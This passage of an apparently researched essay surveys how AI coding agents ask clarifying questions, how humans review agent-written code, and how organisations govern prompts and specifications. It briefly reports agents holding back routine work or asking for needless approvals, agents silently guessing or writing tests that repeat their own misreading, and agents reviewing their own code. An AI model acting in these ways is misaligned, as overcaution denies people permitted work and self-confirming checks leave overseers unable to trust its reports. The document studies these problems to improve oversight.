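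Newer models do far better. In May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported a best result of around 30%. By early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. Opus 4.6 now scores 38% there, up from 24% in the April paper, so some of the difference may come from a change in the test. Most of it must be real, since the leaderboard also lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 4%. An agent is very unlikely to pass one of these tasks without resolving every gap, so the leading models must now find all the gaps in most tasks, in at least one of three attempts. It is still unclear whether they ask as readily when nobody has told them to.

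In the April paper, Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With those values alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. An extra reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped it with other software. However, the reward is the same for every gap, however important, so it gives the model no particular incentive to ask about the choice between erasing and archiving.

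Their results also help show when an agent should ask. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. SWE-Clar's agents, which could also inspect the project files first, did better when they finished asking before they wrote code. Both findings suggest that an agent should explore what exists, ask about what remains open, and then build.

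### Decisions that the code doesn't show

An agent can't find a decision by exploring the code if nobody recorded it there. Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, planted 15 decisions in a fictional company's records and gave Claude Code eight tasks that involved some of them. They work for Brief, and the study tests Brief's product, which retrieves such decisions for an agent. The agent earned 46% of the available points for following the decisions when it had only the code, and 95% when it used Brief.

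Compliance was 0% for the two decisions that left no trace in the code. One required new features to sit behind a switch in a particular service, and the other required a particular library for configuration settings. The researchers tested each decision in only one task, which they ran three times, so the 0% rests on six runs across two tasks. A rate near 0% is also expected, since an agent can follow a rule it has never seen only by luck.

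The 95% is harder to interpret. Brief also produced a specification with acceptance criteria before the work began and gave advice during it, and the agent that used Brief was allowed 30 minutes instead of five. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, and that they scored the agents on the same decisions that Brief retrieves. The agent also failed to consistently follow three of the eight decisions that it could have found in the code. When asked to split a long list of users into pages, it found existing helper functions, concluded that the work was already done and changed nothing.

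Still, looking up a recorded decision takes much less effort than interrupting a colleague. A good record lowers c almost to zero, so checking is worthwhile even when an agent is fairly sure. This requires that somebody has already made the decision and written it down.

### Aporia: a question, a decision and a test

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates such a record as a developer works. The developer types a goal, and Aporia displays yes-or-no questions about open choices, five at a time. For a system that manages papers submitted to a conference, one question might be whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Each question comes with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. The developer answers, can add a comment, and can also record decisions that the questions didn't cover.

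Each answer becomes an entry in a list called the Decision Bank, where the developer can change it later. Aporia also writes tests for each decision. When the developer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the software and runs the tests. Anyone who wants to know why authors can't see their reviewers' names can find the question, the answer and the tests together.

The researchers tried this with 14 people, six of them professional software engineers and the rest students. Each person spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, in varying order. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the participants described the rules they thought their software enforced. One wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the software let those users open the papers.

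With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules that participants described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question with Aporia as with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall. The mental effort they reported did not differ significantly.

The comparison of mismatches is the more useful result for accountability, because a person who has to justify software must first know what it does. The comparison doesn't show that the software was better or that the decisions were wise. The count of decisions is weaker evidence, since Aporia is designed to ask questions and the researchers counted every answer as an active decision. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same participant recorded a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded an author,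 although the system held no data on mentoring or funding.

The tests didn't serve the purpose the researchers had expected either. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests either tool produced, and many found the Decision Bank easier to use. A test can catch a fault without being read, but developers have to read it to see from it that Aporia has misinterpreted their answer. The study was also small and short, and its tasks left many choices open. The researchers don't claim the method suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a fault.

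### The case against asking first

Many people don't want to answer questions before they have seen anything. Four of Aporia's participants found some of its questions irrelevant, and one complained that they were either too detailed or too obvious. Three had trouble changing direction once they had started, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Kasibatla and colleagues accept that people exploring an idea may deliberately leave things unspecified.

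Apart from any impatience with questions, a person may not know whether trial accounts should count as customers until they see a list that includes them. The simulated clients in these benchmarks never have this problem, because the researchers gave them the answers in advance. With real clients, q would be lower and asking would probably recover less than SWE-Clar suggests.

The original Upwork conversations give some idea of how much clients can say early on. Where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the conversation's duration. The rest came later, when the client may have seen some of the work. Building first and adjusting afterwards would catch those, but SWE-Clar's scores dropped when agents asked during coding, which suggests that at least some agents handle late answers badly.

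A rough first version can be a good way of asking. If someone can't say which layout they prefer, an agent can build one in minutes, state its assumptions and wait for a reaction. A wrong layout does little harm, so the rule favours guessing anyway. The same approach is dangerous for the deletion task unless the agent works on a copy of the database and shows the manager which customers would be deleted. Even then, the manager would have to notice that the list includes the customer who is suing the shop.

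## What code review checked, and what happens when people stop reading the code

If the agent never asks about legal holds and the manager doesn't notice the customer who is suing, code review may be the last chance to stop the program before it runs. A colleague can read the query that picks customers for deletion and see that it doesn't exclude records under legal hold.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to a much heavier procedure, the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. People with set roles prepared separately, met to discuss the code, wrote down the defects and checked every repair. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing. Later researchers found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, so the meeting added little. Open-source projects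 reviewed code by email instead, and after GitHub launched in 2008 the pull request became the usual form of review.

In this lighter form of review, most comments are not about defects. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird asked developers at Microsoft in 2013 why they reviewed code, and finding defects was the top answer, as Osmani (2026) recounts in *The Code Nobody Reads*. Yet only 14% of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about defects. Farrag and Saber add that 29% suggested code improvements, and that a later study by Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 15% of comments concerned possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability (how easy the code will be to change later).

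These figures are shares of comments, so they don't measure how many defects review found. A reviewer who writes six comments about naming and one about a crash has still prevented the crash. There is also some evidence that review helps. In three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components whose changes had little participation in review, although neglected components may also be worse for other reasons.

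Review also spread knowledge of the code, so that more than one person could repair it. It put a second colleague's name on each change, so a forum, in Bovens's sense, had two people to question.

### Checking the code against what somebody wanted

A reviewer compares what the code does with what it should do. The reviewer can spot some faults with almost no knowledge of the code's purpose, because nobody wants a program to crash or leak passwords. A misread instruction is harder to spot without that knowledge. If the agent has taken "inactive" to mean "hasn't logged in for two years", the query will correctly implement that rule. A reviewer who has only the manager's sentence has no reason to object, but one who knows that the shop cares about purchases will see the mistake.

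Even before agents arrived, reviewers often didn't know the reasons for a change. Kamalı and colleagues describe understanding those reasons as reviewers' main difficulty, though reviewers could ask the author when a person had written the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list lost intent among the main things that make agent-written code hard to review. They used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory from those claims, largely by hand. According to the theory, a reviewer who doesn't know the intent works more slowly because they must reconstruct it, catches fewer problems even with full effort, and loses the motivation to do the job well. The theory organises practitioners' arguments, and the researchers present it for others to test.

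Reviewers seem to be spending more effort on intent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (three of the four researchers work for Microsoft). Of the developers who compared their work with the time before AI wrote code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solved the right problem. But 44% said that authors now discussed the design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Many reviewers therefore have to judge the purpose of a change with less explanation from its author.

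### More code than anyone can question

At Meta, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer submitted about three times as much code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute over 80% of the growth in changes to agents and report that the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, writes that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and he believes nobody reads that much more code carefully.

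The person who submits the code may not be able to explain it either. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause review for 29.3% of them when the code was AI-written and for 14.6% when it was human-written.

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that beyond a certain volume of changes, nobody can really answer for an approval. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what a change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when someone has made a decision, such as merging a change, but no one had both the authority and the capacity to make it.

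Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which decisions need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a change, so H is six changes a day. If agents produce five, the reviewer can understand them all. If they produce 40, each gets three minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, review stops working as a check rather than just getting worse. The reviewer sees that the automated tests have passed and approves the change. They call this ritual review. They argue that adding more automated checks makes it worse, because a row of passed checks takes less time to look at than the code and draws attention away from it.

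Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data. Their examples are schematic, and they say that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. Without data, it is safer to expect a gradual decline than the sudden break they describe, since a reviewer with 40 changes could read the six riskiest properly and approve the rest with little checking. They also assume that the organisation favours speed over careful checking and that nobody is responsible for a whole batch of changes, both of which are choices. A reviewer with three minutes per change may be unable to answer for the code, but whoever set that pace can still answer for setting it. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest moving responsibility from individual approvals to someone who owns the batch or the system.

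### How people review agent-written code now

Three studies of public GitHub projects compare reviews of agent-written pull requests with reviews of human-written ones. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no review, but many of those came from projects with no human-written ones to compare, so the table uses only projects that had both kinds. Agarwal and colleagues looked at who did the reviewing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers approvals in five projects where the coding agent Devin did nearly all the agent work.

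| Measurement | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No review (Duma and colleagues) | 29% | 35% |
| Only people reviewed it, as a share of reviewed pull requests (Duma and colleagues) | 8% | 25% |
| Only the developer behind the change examined it (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Someone other than the author approved it (*Merged, Not Measured*) | 35% | 53% |
| Merged (*Merged, Not Measured*) | 41% | 80% |

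In shared projects, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get a review, but much of that review came from other software. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The last two rows suggest that reviewers in those five projects were harder on the agent than on colleagues. Once approved, the agent's changes were merged about as often as the human ones (95% and 96%).

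It is less clear whether scrutiny is rising or falling. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

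Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code got better.

Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Both results could be right, because this one measures whether anyone reviewed the code, while the other measures how much reviewers wrote. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their comparison of independent review reverses if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer instead of as the author.

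How much code review developers report depends heavily on the question. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) asked 116 people about reading every line thoroughly before running the code, and only 25% said they did. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it at once. About half of those with at least eight years' experience reported reading thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less.

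In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers fit Devin's low approval rates better than the falling number of comments, but respondents may have been describing how they would like to review.

### The case for leaving the code unread

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, posted, "My current strategy is to not read any of the code". He argued that this was the only way to benefit from his AI agents' speed. Instead, he made the code pass a long series of checks, including unit tests, which try out small parts of a program, and mutation testing, which plants faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. Seemann (2026), who quotes the post in *Releasing AI-generated software*,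 notes that Martin has since retreated from using these checks. Newman and colleagues quote a blunter rule from the agent instructions of StrongDM, a software company: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then observed that reading had never guaranteed it. Programmers have always misread code and missed defects, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from a process without readers. It only has to be better than the one it replaces. Seemann doesn't claim that this has happened yet, but he sees no barrier in principle.

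He worries more about what happens when a defect gets through. He imagines a defendant telling a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the defendant signed off on the release. Better tests might make such cases rarer, but the person who signed off would still need some grounds for doing so.

Meta has tried merging some code without human review on a large scale. Its system, RADAR, estimates the risk of each change, has a language model examine the code, and runs further automatic checks. It can merge changes that pass and sends the rest to human reviewers. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it merged were later reversed a third as often as other changes and had one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

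Those figures show that a company can pick out many changes that rarely cause trouble. They don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it takes the safest changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people. Meta's arrangement also gives the organisation a specific decision to account for, since each part of the company can set its own risk threshold and somebody has to justify that choice.

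Osmani takes a similar position for software generally. He no longer advises people to read every line, but thinks each change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it. He thinks how much reading a team can give up depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. At Anthropic, he writes, an automated reviewer examines nearly every pull request, but a person still approves it and decides how closely to look. Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.

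Guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, require human review of all pull requests, according to Newman and colleagues. The two organizations cite security and the need for human responsibility.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many engineers hold each view. Agarwal and colleagues mapped the arguments but did not count their supporters, and they warn that public writing over-represents enthusiasts and vendors. The camps seem to overlap in Wu and colleagues' survey, where 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have said both, which suggests that some people still read carefully but do not expect to be able to continue.

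Using AI to review code may not relieve reviewers much. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up, though overloaded teams may be most likely to adopt it. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

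### When the tests repeat the mistake

Martin's checks can miss a misread specification when the agent writes both the program and the tests, and more testing doesn't by itself fix this. Suppose the shop's agent decides that "inactive" means no login for two years. One test checks that the program deletes a customer who last logged in three years ago, and another checks that it keeps a customer who logged in yesterday. Both tests pass, but if the manager meant no recent purchases, the program is still wrong, and the tests will fail if anyone corrects it.

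Mutation testing wouldn't help. It might change "two years" to "three years" in the code, or reverse the comparison, and the tests could catch every such change while still enforcing the wrong rule. Full test coverage, which means that the tests run all of the code, has the same limitation. None of these measures would reveal the missing exception for legal holds, because it appears in neither the code nor the tests. Seemann makes the related point that a missing test leaves the software underspecified, perhaps without anyone realising.

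A second agent could write the tests without seeing the code. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings and each agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right one. If their choices are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time, and they will disagree 18% of the time. When they disagree, a failing test lets somebody discover that the instruction has two readings, unless an agent quietly changes the code to fit the test. But if both agents learned the same default, they will be wrong together 10% of the time and never disagree. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer with the same worry about agents that review their own work: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it."

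*Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends checks that don't depend on a language model, such as tools that scan code for known kinds of fault, databases of known vulnerabilities, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs. These checks are good at finding faults that nobody would want, but they can't resolve an ambiguity such as whether a shop cares about logins or purchases.

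A check can catch a misreading only if it uses information that the agent didn't get from the ambiguous sentence. The legal department could supply a list of customers under legal hold and a test that fails if any of them disappears. The manager could work through a few awkward cases by hand, such as a customer who logs in every month but never buys anything. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) surveyed two engineers at a small financial software company, and both similarly said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines.

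The same condition applies to human readers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deletion program contains a misreading that would cost £2,000, and that a reviewer who knows about the lawsuit has a 50% chance of spotting it. Reading the code is then worth £100 on average, which would pay for a fair amount of the reviewer's time. For a program that only archives records, where a mistake costs £20 to reverse, reading the code is worth £1. But a reviewer who knows only the manager's sentence has almost no chance of spotting the misreading, so reading the code is worth very little for this purpose. The shop would do better to show the specification to someone who knows about the lawsuit before the agent starts.

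## Governing prompts and specifications

An agent reads its instruction file at the start of every task, so a careless sentence there can affect far more software than a careless line of code. The same applies to a specification that several agents build from. Some organisations therefore treat these texts as controlled documents, each with a named owner and a version history. They review and test each change before it takes effect, and record which version produced which output.

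### One change to an instruction file

Suppose the online shop's instruction file contains the line "Never remove rows from the live database". The database has become slow, and a developer wants to replace that line with "You may archive customers who have bought nothing for two years. Never archive or erase a record under legal hold."

The head of the data team owns the file. The owner doesn't have to write every rule but should know why each one is there. In this case, the owner remembers that the legal department asked for the ban, so the developer can't treat it as a leftover.

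The developer submits the change as a pull request, which records the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a protocol that an AI model follows when reviewing code. The protocol is under version control, and changes to it go through the same review as code changes. A check of the protocol's own text found references to things that didn't exist.

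Next, somebody reviews the change. A lawyer might point out that the shop keeps its list of legal holds in a spreadsheet that the agent can't open, so the agent can't follow the second sentence. An AI reviewer may be a poor substitute here. One of the five files in Kwon's experiments was an instruction document for agents. A quality-assurance engineer noticed that it broke off mid-section and that placeholders made its code unusable. The AI reviewers missed both faults in the first experiment and in every run of a later re-test.

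The team then tests the change by running the agent on a copy of the database that includes difficult cases, such as the customer who is suing the shop. One successful run proves little, because the agent may behave differently next time. If it breaks the rule in 5% of runs, a single test will pass 95% of the time. The team would need 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

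In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) describes TDAD, a way to automate such testing. One agent turns a description of the desired behaviour into tests, and a second rewrites the prompt until it passes them. Across 24 trials, TDAD succeeded 92% of the time with the original description but only 58% of the time after the description changed. The average pass rate on hidden tests fell from 97% to 78%. Revising a prompt was therefore harder than writing one, although the revised prompts scored 97% on keeping behaviour that wasn't supposed to change.

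Once the new version is in use, the team needs to know which outputs came from it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to record which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes also linking the change to the specification revision, the model and the check results.

Two sessions running at the same time may follow different standing instructions, because a session that started before a change may still be using the old text. The date alone therefore won't show which version an agent read. With Claude Fable 5.2, a stored conversation can fail if its standing instructions are changed partway through, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells developers to change them only in new conversations or to put the new instruction in the latest message.

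This much work on two sentences makes sense for a file that every task depends on, but hardly for a request that somebody types once.

### An unauthorised change at xAI

A review process doesn't help if people can bypass it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 in the morning, somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and made an unauthorised change directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

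xAI restored the previous version of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, so its version history at least was good enough to undo the damage. It also announced three further measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions) on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that, in the wording IT-Online quotes, employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

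Of these measures, only the added checks could have stopped the change. A monitoring team can shorten an incident but not prevent it. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, if the published text is the one running, but nobody outside xAI can block a change.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder reports that xAI attributed the February change to a former OpenAI employee. Blaming an individual may have been fair, but it left a process that let somebody do much the same thing three months later. The public details of both incidents come from xAI.

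### Why the same prompt can produce different behaviour

Even a carefully controlled prompt can stop working as intended, because a new model may interpret the same words differently. In its November 2026 guide to Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to review instructions they wrote for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and suggests both text to add and lines to remove. The problems it lists include agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, so a warning that prevented mistakes by an older model could make the new one stop at every step.

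Developers can also choose an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks. The same level can mean a different amount of thinking in a different model, so Anthropic advises developers to rerun their tests instead of carrying over an old setting. Anthropic also found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

Not every new model requires rewritten prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* said that prompts written for Fable 5 should perform well unchanged, but its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* described the move from Opus 4.8 as a good time to re-evaluate which instructions, tools and guardrails were still necessary. The version number is a poor guide to whether prompts need rewriting, since Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both look like small updates. Anthropic's general guide covers 16 current models and begins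 with model-specific advice.

Knowing why a rule exists is especially useful when a new model replaces an old one. Whoever owns the shop's instruction file can delete a line that compensated for a fault in the old model once tests show the new model doesn't have it, but has to keep a line the legal department asked for, however well the new model behaves.

Anthropic appears to revise its own prompts in the same way. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked system prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1. The older prompt told Claude to use lists only on request or when they were "essential for clarity", and to write reports in prose. The newer one dropped the rule about reports and allowed lists wherever they help with clarity. Breunig attributes such edits to changes in both the models' quirks and the product's design, but the leaked text alone doesn't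 show which caused this one.

A model's behaviour may change even when its name stays the same. When Kwon repeated an experiment on the same files with the same named version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reviews contained noticeably fewer findings. A difference in prompt length explained only part of the drop, and Kwon could not check whether Anthropic was still serving the same model under that name. A team that records only the prompt version and the model's name may therefore be unable to reproduce an output from three months earlier.

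### Approving the specification before the code

Change control governs a text that already exists. Specification-driven development goes further by requiring a person to approve a written specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks before the agent writes any code.

Spec Kit, a free tool that GitHub released in September 2025, has a command for each step in this sequence. In the shop, the specification would define "inactive" as no purchase for two years and require that records under legal hold stay where they are. The plan would have the program move the other inactive records to an archive table and read the holds from the legal department's list. The tasks might be to build the table, import the list, write the query and test it. The manager could approve the specification, and an engineer the plan and tasks. If either spotted a mistake, the agent would have to revise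 a few sentences rather than a finished program.

The tool also checks that the documents are consistent with each other. But if nobody has thought of legal holds, all three documents will omit them and still be consistent. Farrag notes that Spec Kit doesn't automatically verify that a specification is complete, so the specification's quality depends on the people who write it.

Approval also risks becoming a formality, as it can in code review. Farrag cites a report that Spec Kit reduced the work of producing requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes of human steering, plus the agent's time. Nobody has independently validated the figure. If it is right, a person has 15 minutes to absorb documents that colleagues once spent about 12 hours thinking through.

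Critics have compared the approach to waterfall development, an older method in which teams settled the requirements before building and often learned too late that those requirements had changed. The software author Gojko Adzic called the approach "the Revenge of Waterfall". Farrag replies that teams using it keep checking the specification against the software and can revise it. That answers the objection only if they do so, and a client who can't judge a layout without seeing it will still need an early version.

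### SDAD and the ambiguity tax

Spec-Driven Agentic Development (SDAD) is a fuller version of the same idea. It has four phases. A person and an agent first record what the software is for, then turn that record into a machine-readable specification. Agents write the code and tests, and separate agents check the result against the specification. Nguyen and Nguyen insist that a person sign off before release. They call this person a Spec Architect, whose main job is to state intentions precisely.

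They justify the effort with an equation for what they call the ambiguity tax:

H(C) ≈ α × e^(−βC)

C is the clarity of the specification, from 0 to 1. H(C) is the expected probability that the agent hallucinates, or makes something up. α is that probability when C is 0, and β determines how quickly it falls as C increases. Both α and β are positive.

Nguyen and Nguyen stipulate the equation rather than derive it from measurements. They say that empirical data is consistent with it, but they give no values for α or β. From a study of the coding tool Cursor, they report results on development speed and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), not hallucination. They list four components of a good specification, including completeness and the absence of contradictions, but acknowledge that there is no agreed way yet to turn these into a score.

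How much a clearer specification helps depends on the missing numbers. Suppose α is 0.8. If β is 3, moving from no clarity to full clarity reduces the probability of hallucination from 0.8 to 0.04, which could justify days of work on a specification. If β is 0.5, the probability falls only to 0.49. The equation also implies diminishing returns. With β at 3, the first half of the improvement in clarity removes more than four times as much risk as the second, so at some point a team should stop refining the specification and start building.

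A single clarity score would also miss some of the worst errors. The instruction "Delete customers who have been inactive for two years" is clear enough, but it omits the rule about legal holds.

Elsewhere in the same report, Nguyen and Nguyen define the ambiguity tax differently, as the gap between the tokens (units of text that vendors charge for) that a feature should have needed and the number it actually used. A team could calculate this from its bills if it had a sensible estimate of the tokens needed. But an agent that silently misreads "inactive" and finishes at the first attempt uses no extra tokens, so this measure would miss the most damaging kind of ambiguity. The amounts are also small. In their illustrative example, tokens cost about 20 cents of a $600 project, and a hundred times as many would cost only $20. The more serious consequences of ambiguity are the time people spend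 on repairs and the harm done by a wrong program.

The argument for SDAD also relies on the claim that agents "execute intent as written". The evidence on satisficing and silent guesses suggests they often don't. The advice to be precise still holds, since an agent that guesses needs precise instructions at least as much as one that follows them literally. But the evidence undermines the assumption that precise instructions are enough, which is presumably one reason SDAD includes independent verification.

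### The Specification Governance Model

An organisation can't put every small change through four phases, so it has to decide how much control each task needs. Farrag's Specification Governance Model bases this decision on transaction cost economics, Oliver Williamson's theory of why some exchanges need only a simple purchase while others need detailed contracts or direct control.

The theory considers three features of an exchange. One is asset specificity, meaning how much value something loses outside its intended use. The others are uncertainty about what the other party will do and how often the exchange takes place. Farrag applies all three to code from an agent and derives three propositions:

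- The more closely code is tied to one system, the more a team should specify in advance instead of reviewing afterwards.
- The less predictable the agent's work is, the more the specification should move from ordinary prose to tests or other forms that a machine can check.
- The more often a team uses agents, the more it should invest in shared rules. A set of rules that takes 20 hours to write adds an hour to each of 20 tasks, but little more than a minute to each of 1,000.

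Farrag then turns the propositions into a practical guide. The "constitution" in the last row is a set of project-wide principles that every specification must follow.

| Task | Likely harm from a mistake | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, new project | Cosmetic | Review after the agent writes the code |
| Self-contained, established project | A function stops working | Written description and tests |
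| Affects several parts of the system | A function stops working | Approved specification or tests before the agent starts |
| Affects several parts of the system | Security or data problem | Constitution |

The shop's deletion program doesn't fit any row, because it is self-contained but could destroy data. Farrag's accompanying advice fills that gap by recommending a constitution for any task that directly handles personal information. The guide sensibly varies the control from task to task, and it is consistent with the earlier calculation that reading code is worth more when a mistake would be serious. But the propositions come from economic theory, and Farrag didn't test them by measuring the specificity or uncertainty of any code and checking which control worked best.

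Treating an agent as a party to a contract also raises a difficulty. Williamson's theory assumes that people may exploit gaps in a contract for their own advantage. Farrag accepts that agents have no such motive but argues that this makes no practical difference, because unpredictable work needs monitoring whatever makes it unpredictable. But a contract with a person also works by threatening consequences, and an agent has nothing to lose. If nobody checks the work, a written specification will restrain an agent less than it would a contractor.

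### Whether a stricter process reduces errors

Li and colleagues' test on freelance jobs showed that agents do better with fuller requirements. That supports writing down more of the requirements, but it doesn't show that approving a specification, a plan and a list of tasks in turn adds anything, because the agents received complete requirements without that process.

Farrag offers some direct evidence from a pilot with 14 engineers in three teams at one company. They worked as usual with AI tools for two months, then used Spec Kit for two months. Rollbacks (reversals of a release) fell from 2–4 a month to at most 1. The share of changed lines that developers reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18% to 6–10%. New features took 6–9 working days instead of 8–12, even though writing a specification and plan for a medium-sized feature took 45–90 minutes.

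These results are encouraging but weak. No team worked without Spec Kit in the second period, so better models or easier work could explain the improvement. Farrag also assembled the figures afterwards from company systems and the engineers' own reports, and presents them as approximate.

Kwon tested a related idea under tighter conditions with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see whether that part matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed five files with two different prompts. One was a structured protocol that told it to examine four aspects of the code and then challenge its own findings. The other was a one-sentence request to find all the design and security defects. A quality-assurance engineer had already listed eight faults in the files.

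The protocol seemed to help in the first comparison, where the model fully identified two of the eight faults with it and none without it. But both reviews took place in the same session, and the person who scored them knew which was which. Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions, with a grader that didn't know which prompt had produced each review. This time the model found six of a possible 24 faults with the protocol and five with the single sentence.

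Kwon next ran a larger test of 184 reviews, fixing the design and the rules for judging it in advance. It used 16 known faults and two newer models, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5. When partial identifications counted, the protocol did worse than the single sentence by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 14.6. When only full identifications counted, it did worse by 6.3 points, a difference that could have been chance. On that measure, the larger model beat the smaller one by 16.7 points. A repeat with the previous generation of models again found no advantage for the protocol.

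The test has limits. The protocol was about 54 kilobytes long, so its length may have hurt more than its structure helped. Only about 12 of the faults were informative, since the models almost never found the other four, and all the models came from one company. More importantly, Kwon studied AI code review, not specification-driven development, so the result doesn't refute SDAD or Spec Kit. It counts against assuming that a longer written procedure makes a model more careful. It also fits poorly with Farrag's conclusion that specification discipline, not model capability, limits the reliability of AI-assisted software. Kwon's first result alone would have given the opposite impression.

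### Why a written rule is not a gate

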